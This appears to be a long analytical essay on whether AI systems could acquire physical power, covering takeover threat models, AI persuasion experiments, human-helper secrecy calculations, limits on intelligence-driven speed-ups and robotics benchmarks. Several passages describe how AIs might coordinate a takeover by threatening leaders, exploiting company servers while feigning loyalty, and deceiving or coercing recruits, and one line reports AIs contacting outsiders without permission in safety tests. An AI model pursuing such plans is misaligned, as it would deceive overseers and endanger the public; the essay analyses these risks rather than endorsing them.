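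- The systems want to do this and cooperate with one another.

Karnofsky assumes the motive and the cooperation for the sake of argument. In his scenario, the human allies who officially owned the systems' headquarters would receive valuable inventions or instructions for making money. The systems might use threats to win over political leaders or the heads of AI companies. They could also exploit security holes in a company's servers to appear to work for the company while pursuing their own plans. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

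In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking. Their examples include crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. When OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back. The model had flattered them but had not tried to build a following. Language models have also planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

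These examples are weak evidence that an AI could get people to carry out a takeover. A new AI lacks the outside organisation that an imprisoned crime boss can use to punish disobedience. GPT-4o's users were asking for a product they liked, which required little sacrifice. The storytelling event comes closest to an AI organising people, but its guests came for entertainment. Software can evidently bring people to a place, but it is much harder to keep them working there for years.

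### Factories, friends and a mine in Chile

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, particularly doubts that AI systems could build an army. In a reply to readers, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. In most rich countries it would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. It would also have to recruit many skilled workers, who would realise they were building killer robots, and some of them would tell the government.

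Even on a deserted island, the AI might spend years building a port and an airport before it could start on the factories, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could produce plenty of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment, which needs larger sites.

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lee adds that chess players start with equal pieces, while a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. In the Second World War, scientists designed the atomic bomb and broke German codes, but none of them gained much political power, because only governments could mobilise the people and factories their ideas required. Lee also expects competitors to match the first superhuman AI within months, so that AI would have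 to outwit people who could get advice from the second-best one.

Elsewhere on Understanding AI, Lee argues that an AI would be bad at winning allies. People are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and he thinks persuasion works best in person, less well by phone and worst by text. An AI starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone in person. If it asked many employees of one company oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell its staff not to answer.

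Even an AI with many helpers would need them in the right places. Lee makes this point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. People have to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and deal with whatever the machines in a Chilean mine can't handle. The AI would depend on workers scattered across the world, any of whom could refuse, and it could not gather them all in one guarded compound.

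### What if people want the factories?

Many of the obstacles Lee describes disappear if the AI does not have to hide. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects the United States and China to feel something like wartime pressure to build robot economies, and he expects their own AI systems to explain the advantages to them. An AI working for a government could get permits and a workforce. Its workers would have nothing suspicious to report, because everybody would know what the factory made and think it served their country.

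Lee accepts much of this. In another reply to a reader, he calls it plausible that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI could acquire physical power that nobody gave it. Lee admits that people may lack the discipline to withhold such power from AI, and companies that can save money by handing over control will have a strong reason to do so.

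The wartime scientists worked openly for governments they wanted to win, and did not try to take power themselves. Their example shows that leaders can control loyal experts, but gives little evidence about whether leaders can control experts who secretly want something else.

Asking the second-best AI for help is a good defence if it is on our side. Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems cooperate with one another, so it would not be. Lee expects developers to be able to give copies of a model different goals, which would make cooperation harder. If he is right, Karnofsky's enormous population of AIs would split into rival groups, some of them working for people.

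The AI systems Karnofsky describes might also not need a secret robot factory. He suggests that they could break into computers around the world until they could disable or control most of the equipment other people rely on. Lee's points about permits and heavy equipment do not apply to that plan, but the AI would still depend on people to keep the equipment running.

### Can an AI talk people round?

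Lee's claim about persuasion is easier to test than his claims about armies, and recent experiments partly contradict it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

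The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

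Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they shifted opinions by only about one point more than before, which could be chance. The AI lost its lead over them when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. In the first experiment, the debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second.

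Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI persuades better because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. An AI might lose much of its lead in spoken conversation, where nobody can follow hundreds of words a second.

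The fourth experiment tested whether people would give up money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

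Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

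The experiments show that an AI can persuade strangers in text better than skilled human strangers can. They do not test Lee's claim that a trusted friend or a meeting in person works better still. The participants had also signed up for paid studies, and giving away part of a small bonus is very different from breaking the law or keeping a dangerous secret. Because the effects fade, an AI that wanted lasting loyalty would probably have to keep talking to its recruits. It would have the capacity to do so, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

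### Workers with earpieces

An AI would also have to make its recruits useful. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that coaching unskilled builders by phone could be a step before robots do the work. The builders' eyes, balance and hands would do what the action layer does for a robot.

This works best for jobs made up of simple steps that are hard to put in the right order, such as wiring a control panel from a diagram. It helps less when a single step takes skill. An AI can tell a beginner that the weld is drifting, but the beginner still needs practice to hold the torch steady.

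When Cotra asked Lee about workers directed through cameras and earpieces, he said an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't.

Many people already take instructions from software at work. Ride-hailing apps assign passengers to drivers and suggest routes. One of Lee's readers on Understanding AI pointed out that Amazon warehouse staff pick and pack items as a computer system directs, so if a hostile AI took over the system, they might send out its orders without noticing. Lee called this a good example but could not see how an AI would get from misdirected parcels and swarms of small drones to control of the world.

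AI agents have begun to give people tasks too, for instance in trials where they run small shops. In safety tests, AI systems have sometimes contacted outsiders without permission.

These cases show that people will follow detailed instructions from software if they are paid and the work seems normal. But drivers and warehouse staff also know that a company is responsible for the software, that laws limit what the company can demand, and that they can quit. Their obedience is therefore weak evidence that people would keep working for an AI that had overthrown their government.

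### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI direction could raise the world's physical output about tenfold. Forethought describes the estimate as rough and reaches it by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
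| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers take manual jobs once AI does their old ones |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. The AI would watch workers through phones or other sensors, advise each one as they worked, redesign how factories operate and coordinate large projects. Forethought thinks this could in principle happen "quite quickly", because it needs better AI but no new kinds of robot. In practice, the speed would also depend on regulation and people's ability to adapt.

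The researcher David Manheim objects that the estimate assumes a normal distribution of productivity, in which very few workers are far from the average. With a fat-tailed distribution, the best workers could be many times better than average, and raising everyone to their level would achieve far more. Suppose the AI raises everyone to the level of the worker who outperforms 99% of the others. If output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 43% of the average, that worker produces twice the average. If instead the logarithm of output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same worker produces about six times the average. The total gain would then be 36 times (6 × 3 × 2).

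Benjamin Todd, who has reviewed research on differences in productivity, replied that studies usually find a normal distribution even when they measure output objectively. He said very uneven distributions appear more clearly in elite knowledge work. Manheim had already noted that most studies measure kinds of performance that leave no room for extreme differences. That may be true, but the same is true of many manual jobs. Even with coaching, nobody on an assembly line can work six times as fast as the line moves, so the AI would have to redesign the line.

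Ten could also be too high. The best firms may be more productive partly because they hire the best workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. Manual workers already outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce would not double even if every office worker joined it.

The extra labour would also have to share the existing machines. In a standard economic model, if the stock of machines stays the same, output grows roughly as labour to the power of 0.6. Doubling both the number of manual workers and their productivity would quadruple effective labour, which would multiply output by 4⁰·⁶, or about 2.3. With the threefold gain from better organisation, output would rise about sevenfold. That would still give whoever directed it an enormous advantage, but it would require cooperation from a large share of the world's workers.

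### How many helpers can keep a secret?

People might help an AI for very different reasons, which affect how many it could recruit and how easily they could expose it.

| Helper | Why they help | What they know | Main weakness for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | They share its goal or expect a reward when it wins | That they are helping an AI, and roughly what it wants | Such people are rare, and finding them means approaching many others |
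| Paid | They want the wages | Their own task, but perhaps not the real employer | They may leave if the pay stops or the work looks criminal |
| Deceived | They believe the work has a harmless purpose | A false story | One discovery can turn them all against it |
| Coerced | They fear exposure or violence | That somebody is threatening them | They have a strong reason to seek help |

In practice these categories overlap. For example, an AI would probably deceive most of its paid helpers about who was paying them.

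A plan quickly becomes harder to keep secret as more helpers know about it. Suppose each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plan. The chance that n helpers all keep the secret is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. If a convincing false story cut each person's chance of exposing the plan to one in 100,000, the AI could use 10,000 people and still have a 90% chance of keeping the secret. A hidden plan therefore works best if the AI either tells only a handful of people or uses a large number without telling them about it.

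Real helpers are not independent, because they talk to each other and one person's doubts can spread. But the police may not believe the first person who reports that an AI is plotting against humanity.

Recruiting is also risky. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help, an AI that asked people at random would have to approach about 10,000 for each recruit, and any of the others could report it. For recruiting, finding out who might agree before asking them matters more than shifting the average person's opinion by 13 points.

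How much human help an AI needs depends on its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Few people would then have to keep the plan secret, but the AI would have to be extraordinarily good at getting results from a few experiments. A secret army would take thousands of skilled workers, and Lee's objection is strongest in this case. Running an economy would take millions of people, far too many for the AI to keep its purpose secret, so it would have to pay them openly or force them to work. Forcing them would require guards, who would have to be either robots or people the AI could rely on.

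AI systems will need fewer people as machines take over more of the work. Cotra guesses that they currently depend on tens of millions of people. Once they need only hundreds or thousands, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover much more feasible.

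## Which physical steps can better thinking shorten?

An AI system with as many helpers as it could use would still have to wait while they built things and ran experiments. Even if it thought a hundred times faster than people, concrete would harden and bacteria would grow at the same rate. How much the system could speed up a project depends on how much of the project's time is spent thinking, and on how much of the remaining time can be cut by better thinking.

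### Five limits on what intelligence can do

In a 2024 essay, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot hardly helps. He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and he lists five other things that might run short when intelligence is plentiful.

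| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | An experiment on animals can take months | A test on cells in a dish that gives the same answer sooner |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies that orbit one another will move | Plans that do not depend on the prediction |
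| Constraints from humans | In Amodei's view, regulation or misplaced fear held back supersonic flight | Better rules, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back severely at first and then to matter less, as AI systems find ways round all of them except the laws of physics. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is true and consistent with Amodei's view. They disagree about how much a far more intelligent system could gain by finding such ways. The answer depends on the steps in each project, so a general list of limits cannot settle it.

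### What happens to a ten-year project

Suppose a project takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six of building things and waiting for results. If the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take six years, so it would go 10/6, or about 1.7, times as fast. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If thinking makes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

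1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Here p is 0.4. Thinking ten times faster speeds up the project 1.56 times, and thinking a hundred times faster only 1.66 times.

The fraction p differs greatly between fields. In mathematics it is close to one, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can often check a proof. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where checking is fairly fast. For example, AI is solving several old problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős each month.

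A better thinker can also shorten the six years by planning better experiments. Suppose those years consist of twelve six-month experiments, run one after another.

| Change, added to those above | Thinking (years) | Building and waiting (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Better choices make six experiments enough | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |
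| The six run in three rounds of two | 0 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Better equipment cuts each round to four months | 0 | 1 | 10 |

With these invented numbers, instant thinking saves four years, and better use of the physical steps saves another five. The remaining year consists of three rounds that must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result. Amodei likewise thinks experiments have a "latency" and need a minimum number of repeats, although many can run in parallel.

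He guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, roughly the tenfold gain in the table's last row. He is very sceptical that it could fit a hundred years into one, because too many things would have to go right first time. He expects as much as a tenfold gain mainly because he thinks about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and many of these discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This example benefits from hindsight, because CRISPR was then one oddity among many, and a clever researcher might have had to test a large number of them to find the useful one.

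Running tests in parallel can save more time, but the number of tests rises steeply with the number of choices. If a design involves three choices with ten options each, an engineer who can settle them one at a time needs 30 tests in three rounds. Testing every combination at once takes one round but 1,000 tests. With six choices, the engineer needs either 60 tests in six rounds or a million in one. A planner can replace many rounds with one only if it can rule out most of the options in advance.

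AI systems are getting better at designing proteins that work in laboratory tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40% of one Anthropic model's designs for proteins that attach to a particular target worked, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition. At those rates, a laboratory that wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need to test six designs instead of 80. The comparison comes from Anthropic, covers a single target, and may partly reflect better design software. A laboratory that can test 80 designs at once would save money by testing fewer, but hardly any time.

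### Calculating instead of testing

On Understanding AI, Lee accepts that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers, but says somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader replied that physical tests are only a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything, and that engineers don't build prototype skyscrapers to see whether they fall down. Lee answered that every simulation has to simplify, and that only a physical test can reveal whether it has left out something important. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification.

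Calculation replaces many tests in skyscraper design, but it relies on the results of earlier tests. Engineers have measured steel and concrete for well over a century, and they add safety margins for whatever they have missed. Even so, in 1978 the structural engineer of the new Citicorp tower in New York learned that the builders had bolted joints he had designed as welds. He recalculated the wind loads and concluded that a severe storm could bring the tower down, so welders reinforced the joints. A new rocket engine has smaller safety margins and less experience behind it, so calculation can replace fewer of its tests.

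A superintelligence can get ahead of its opponents without eliminating tests, if it runs few enough of them quickly enough.

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of a computer taking over from experiments. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to work out in a laboratory. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules. Its database holds more than 200 million predictions, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei regards it as a proof of principle because it succeeded where decades of physical modelling had not, though he calls it a narrow tool.

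AlphaFold could do this because experimenters had worked out around 170,000 structures and put them in a public archive. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to specialised data that took decades to collect. A planner can expect similar success where people have already done many experiments of the same kind and recorded the results in a consistent form.

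No such archive exists for how people respond to drugs that nobody has taken yet, so developers still need clinical trials. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A drug with a d of 0.2 therefore needs 400 patients per group, while one with an effect four times as large needs only 25. Better thinking could shrink trials by producing more effective drugs.

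A smaller trial can miss rare harms, and it is not always shorter. Doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. And whatever the size of the trial, people have to take a drug for five years before doctors can learn whether it is safe over that period.

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing, and the final trials had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease. Amodei puts the approval time at nine months and argues that about two would have been enough. A good planner could have saved some of that time, for instance by choosing trial sites where the virus was spreading fastest. Trials of drugs against ageing are harder to shorten, because the drugs' effects take decades to appear.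 Amodei thinks progress may depend on finding something measurable in the body that reliably shows the effects much earlier.

### What people did in the AI-directed laboratory

Anthropic set up a biology group and laboratory in 2026 to find out how much of this work its model Claude could take over. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

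The task was to find something unusual in enormous databases of genetic sequences. This was a bottleneck, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, because ordinary search programs find only features specified in advance. So experts still have to look through the results for oddities, while the databases double in size every four years.

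According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidates and then to 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy noticed a repeating stretch of DNA that resembled CRISPR beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Anthropic says an experienced scientist can need weeks or months for such an analysis.

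People chose which family of enzymes to search, told Claude to look for interesting new examples, reviewed its reports and did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior experts in the field. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery is the arrangement around it. Early experiments found that the viruses copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

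Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. He says his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He suggests that information from it may have reached the model, but thinks it more likely that people gave the search more direction than the announcement implied. Anthropic denies using his research.

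The dispute affects how much thinking time the project appears to have saved. If Claude had learned about the pattern from Mestre, or if experts had steered it towards the right place, 21 hours would be the time it took to rediscover something. The physical part of the timeline is the same either way. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, and the experiments needed to do that have barely begun.

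A second project, described in Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026), involved more laboratory work and produced the first three-dimensional structure of a vault from simple, bacteria-like cells. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles made of many copies of a protein and are common in animal cells. Claude searched about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the vault protein and helped choose 44 to test. Fifteen of these yielded usable protein, and seven formed vault-like particles. The search made the experiments far more efficient than testing proteins picked at random, but it could not predict which candidates would work.

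Claude also helped shorten some physical steps. Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* reports that purifying the particles took about 90 minutes instead of three days, and that Claude produced the first full structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. But one of its suggestions interfered with an experiment and delayed the team by two weeks. The whole study took less than four months, according to 凤凰网's *Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构，3天纯化流程缩至90分钟* (2026), so that delay took up more than a tenth of the time.

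Outside experts were impressed but cautious. Leonard Rome, who co-discovered vaults in 1986 and now advises the project, said it was hard to separate the contributions of Claude and the company's huge resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). The bioinformatician Yuzhen Ye thought the work relied at least as much on conventional experiments as on AI.

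Robots could in principle take over lab work. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that they are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost without thinking. Until they can, a faster planner will often have to wait for a person to finish the lab work.

### Parts, permits and coordination

Large construction projects involve less scientific uncertainty than developing a new drug, but they are slow for other reasons. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) criticises a forecast that AI will soon lead to vast computing sites and robot factories. Making much more of an advanced product requires making more of all its components. People also have to move the materials and approve the plans, which takes time. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next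 collider.

The collider is an odd example, because planning is what a better thinker might speed up. Many other delays are also partly planning problems. Suppose a new data centre needs a permit, which takes 12 months, and then 18 months of construction. It also needs a large transformer, which takes 30 months to arrive. Ordering the transformer on the first day, rather than after getting the permit, cuts the total wait from 42 months to 30 without making any step faster. A system that tracked thousands of parts could find many such savings, and its copies could answer suppliers' questions at any hour.

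Ordering early is risky because the authorities may refuse the permit. It also works better for one builder than for everyone, because if every builder ordered transformers a year earlier, the factories would have a longer queue. Someone would have to build more factories to shorten it.

Permits can be slow because the paperwork is incomplete, because the law gives residents time to object, or because residents do object. An AI could write a flawless application in an afternoon, but that would only prevent the delays caused by incomplete paperwork. The AI might also persuade some objectors or offer them compensation. A government that badly wanted the data centre could overrule them, as governments do in wartime, but that takes political power more than intelligence.

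### Could microscopic machines replace factories?

Some people think a superintelligence could avoid most building sites. *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, described molecule-sized machines that would assemble products from individual molecules and copy themselves. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological devices that can also copy themselves. She thinks this could make AI self-sufficient before good humanoid robots do, and finds it hard to justify giving it a very low probability.

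The best reason to take the idea seriously is that living cells already do something similar. A bacterium builds a copy of itself from simple chemicals, sometimes in less than an hour. The ability to copy itself would also make the first device far more valuable than the first robot from a factory. A device with the mass of a bacterium, about 10⁻¹² grams, would need 60 doublings to become a tonne of devices. At one doubling a day, with unlimited materials and energy, that would take two months. Experiments on tiny things can be cheap, and researchers can run many at once. AlphaFold has also shown that computation can solve at least one hard problem about molecules.

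Critics doubt both the designs and the speed. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a mechanical arm made of atoms would be too bulky to place single atoms precisely, and that the atoms would stick to it. Drexler replied that cells build precise molecules without such arms. Smalley answered that cells do their chemistry in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. His first objection hardly applies to the partly biological devices that Cotra describes, but his second still matters because an AI would need materials that living things do not make to replace its own chips.

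Lee thinks a sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way to build such devices, but he finds it plausible that this would take a new kind of technology and decades of development. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can also land on a branch.

Biologists have studied vaults for forty years and know the structure of the human version in detail, but they still don't know what vaults are for. Predicting the shape of a part is much easier than predicting what it will do among thousands of others. Suppose a device had a hundred new parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working as designed. The chance that all of them would work first time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Designers would avoid these odds by testing the parts separately and in parallel, but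 they would still find new faults when they put the parts together.

The time needed depends mainly on how many rounds of testing have to follow one another and how long each takes. Fifty rounds of a week each would take less than a year, while fifty rounds of six months would take 25 years. Nobody knows either number for a device that hasn't been designed. Bacteria prove that self-copying machines are possible, but evolution took an enormous number of trials to produce them. A superintelligence would need far fewer trials if it could predict most of the faults, but it would have to run the first rounds to find out how good its predictions were.

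## How well do AI systems perform physical tasks, and how is this measured?

People or machines must do the physical work in every round of testing. In Anthropic's search for new enzymes, people did all of it. How soon machines could replace them depends on the real-world capability gap, the difference between what an AI system achieves on a computer or on paper and what it achieves in physical work. Researchers study this gap by letting AI control robots, giving AI's advice to people who work with their hands, and putting AI in charge of small shops. Robots already at work provide further evidence, but their owners publish little of it.

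### What software scores leave out

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that completes half of the tasks that take people four hours has a time horizon of four hours.

The time a person needs for a physical task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Most people can button a shirt in a minute but might take a day to find a fault in a program, yet the shirt is often harder for current AI systems. Failures are also easier to recover from in software. A program that crashes during a test usually leaves everything else unchanged, so the system can try again at once, whereas if a robot drops an egg, someone has to replace the egg and clean the floor.

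Andon Labs is a company that tests AI in everyday jobs. Its post *LLM robots can't pass butter* describes an office robot that could solve maths problems no one at the company could, but kept driving off the stairs when staff asked it to clean.

Physical tests are slower and more expensive than software tests. *X2Real* (2026) explains that each trial ties up a robot and often a person, who must arrange the objects, watch for danger, judge the result and put everything back. Laboratories also use different robots and rooms, so their results are hard to compare. Many researchers therefore test mainly in simulation or run only a few trials on real machines.

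### Robots that practise without people

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used AI to do most of this work. The team, from Nvidia and two American universities, built eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras and its own coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself). They compared agents based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

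In the first stage, the agents wrote programs to keep the arms within safe limits, judge whether each attempt had worked and return the objects to their starting positions. People helped by providing a few minutes of successful and failed examples and specifying how accurate and fast the judging had to be. One program, for example, checks from two angles whether a zip tie's strap passes through its head.

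The agents then worked alone. They read research papers, rewrote the robots' training code, ran trials and studied the recordings to find out what went wrong. They could also copy ideas from one another. In this way they reached 99% success at pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, putting pins into holes four millimetres wide and cutting a zip tie.

Adding robots sped up the work, but with diminishing returns. Going from one station to eight cut the block task from about five hours to two, and the pin task from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The agents spent more of their time reading each other's work, so each robot stood idle for longer.

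The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds because Xiao and colleagues allowed eight tries, so the robots could have failed often and still reached it. If the tries were independent, a robot with only a 44% chance of success on each would succeed at least once in eight tries 99% of the time. The robots could see what had gone wrong before trying again, and the team reasonably counts recovery as part of the skill.

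In the pin task, the agents had to succeed 50 times in a row. A robot with a true success rate of 94% would pass that test about once in 20 tries. The trials began at the hardest part, with the pin already near the hole, so they did not test whether the robot could find the box on a cluttered bench.

All three agents solved the block task in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robots, where friction and the robots' own behaviour varied from trial to trial. Testing only in simulation would not have revealed these failures.

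Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Import AI 463* that the main limit on extending the method is that such a system can only take on tasks it can score and reset automatically. He says more complicated tasks would probably still need people to do this. For example, a machine can easily pull a pin out again, but it would have much more trouble restoring a flooded basement for another attempt at the plumbing.

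The robots also did not learn how to improve themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that learning to grasp things more reliably does not enable a robot to edit its own training program. In ENPIRE, the coding agents edited the training program, within limits that people had helped to set.

### What happens with many different tasks?

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as turning a key in a lock and hanging up a shirt. He thought the hardest might take a year or more. Within months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson, who had believed useful home robots were at least 15 years away, now says they are at least six years away.

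The company had a person steer the robot through a task hundreds of times and then trained a model on the recordings. Holson warns that the robot may fail if the table, lighting or sock changes. He thinks each step towards handling such variety takes about ten times as much data, so days of recording become weeks or months. A video of a successful attempt doesn't show how many attempts failed.

Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) tried to measure performance across a wider range of situations in *RoboArena*. Testers at seven universities and institutes compared pairs of robot models in the real world, without a fixed list of tasks. They ran over 600 trials with seven models, and didn't know which model was which when comparing them. RoboArena uses such comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

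*MESA* (2026) compares these ratings with a newer simulated test. The two rankings broadly agree, with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and π0-FAST at the top. A high rating only means that a model does better than the others tested, so a model that succeeds once in ten attempts will rank first if the others never succeed.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured success directly by testing ten models on 18 tasks with three kinds of two-armed robot. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with each scene reset to match a stored picture. π0.5 came first with a success rate of 12.8%. It stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten but never hung up mugs, plugged in a charger or put the cap on a pen. The model in last place failed all 180 attempts.

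Experts who steered the same arms by hand succeeded every time, which shows that the arms were physically capable of every task. Each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the training data, so an ordinary person would have done worse.

Chen and colleagues also ran 42 tasks in simulation. The best of 30 models succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 76% for experts using virtual-reality controls. Changing the background, lighting and clutter lowered almost every model's score. On one group of tasks, the model ranked first overall fell from 22 points out of 100 to 1.6, which supports Holson's warning about the table and the sock.

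### A language model at the controls

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) used the same simulated tasks to test whether a language model could steer a robot directly, without an action layer trained on robot data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received three camera images and output where each hand should go next, and a conventional program calculated the joint movements.

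Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.3%. Astra had an advantage over the specialised models, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, succeeded in only 0.9% of trials with the same set-up.

Astra did best at tasks that required it to understand what the person wanted and worst at those that needed precise movement.

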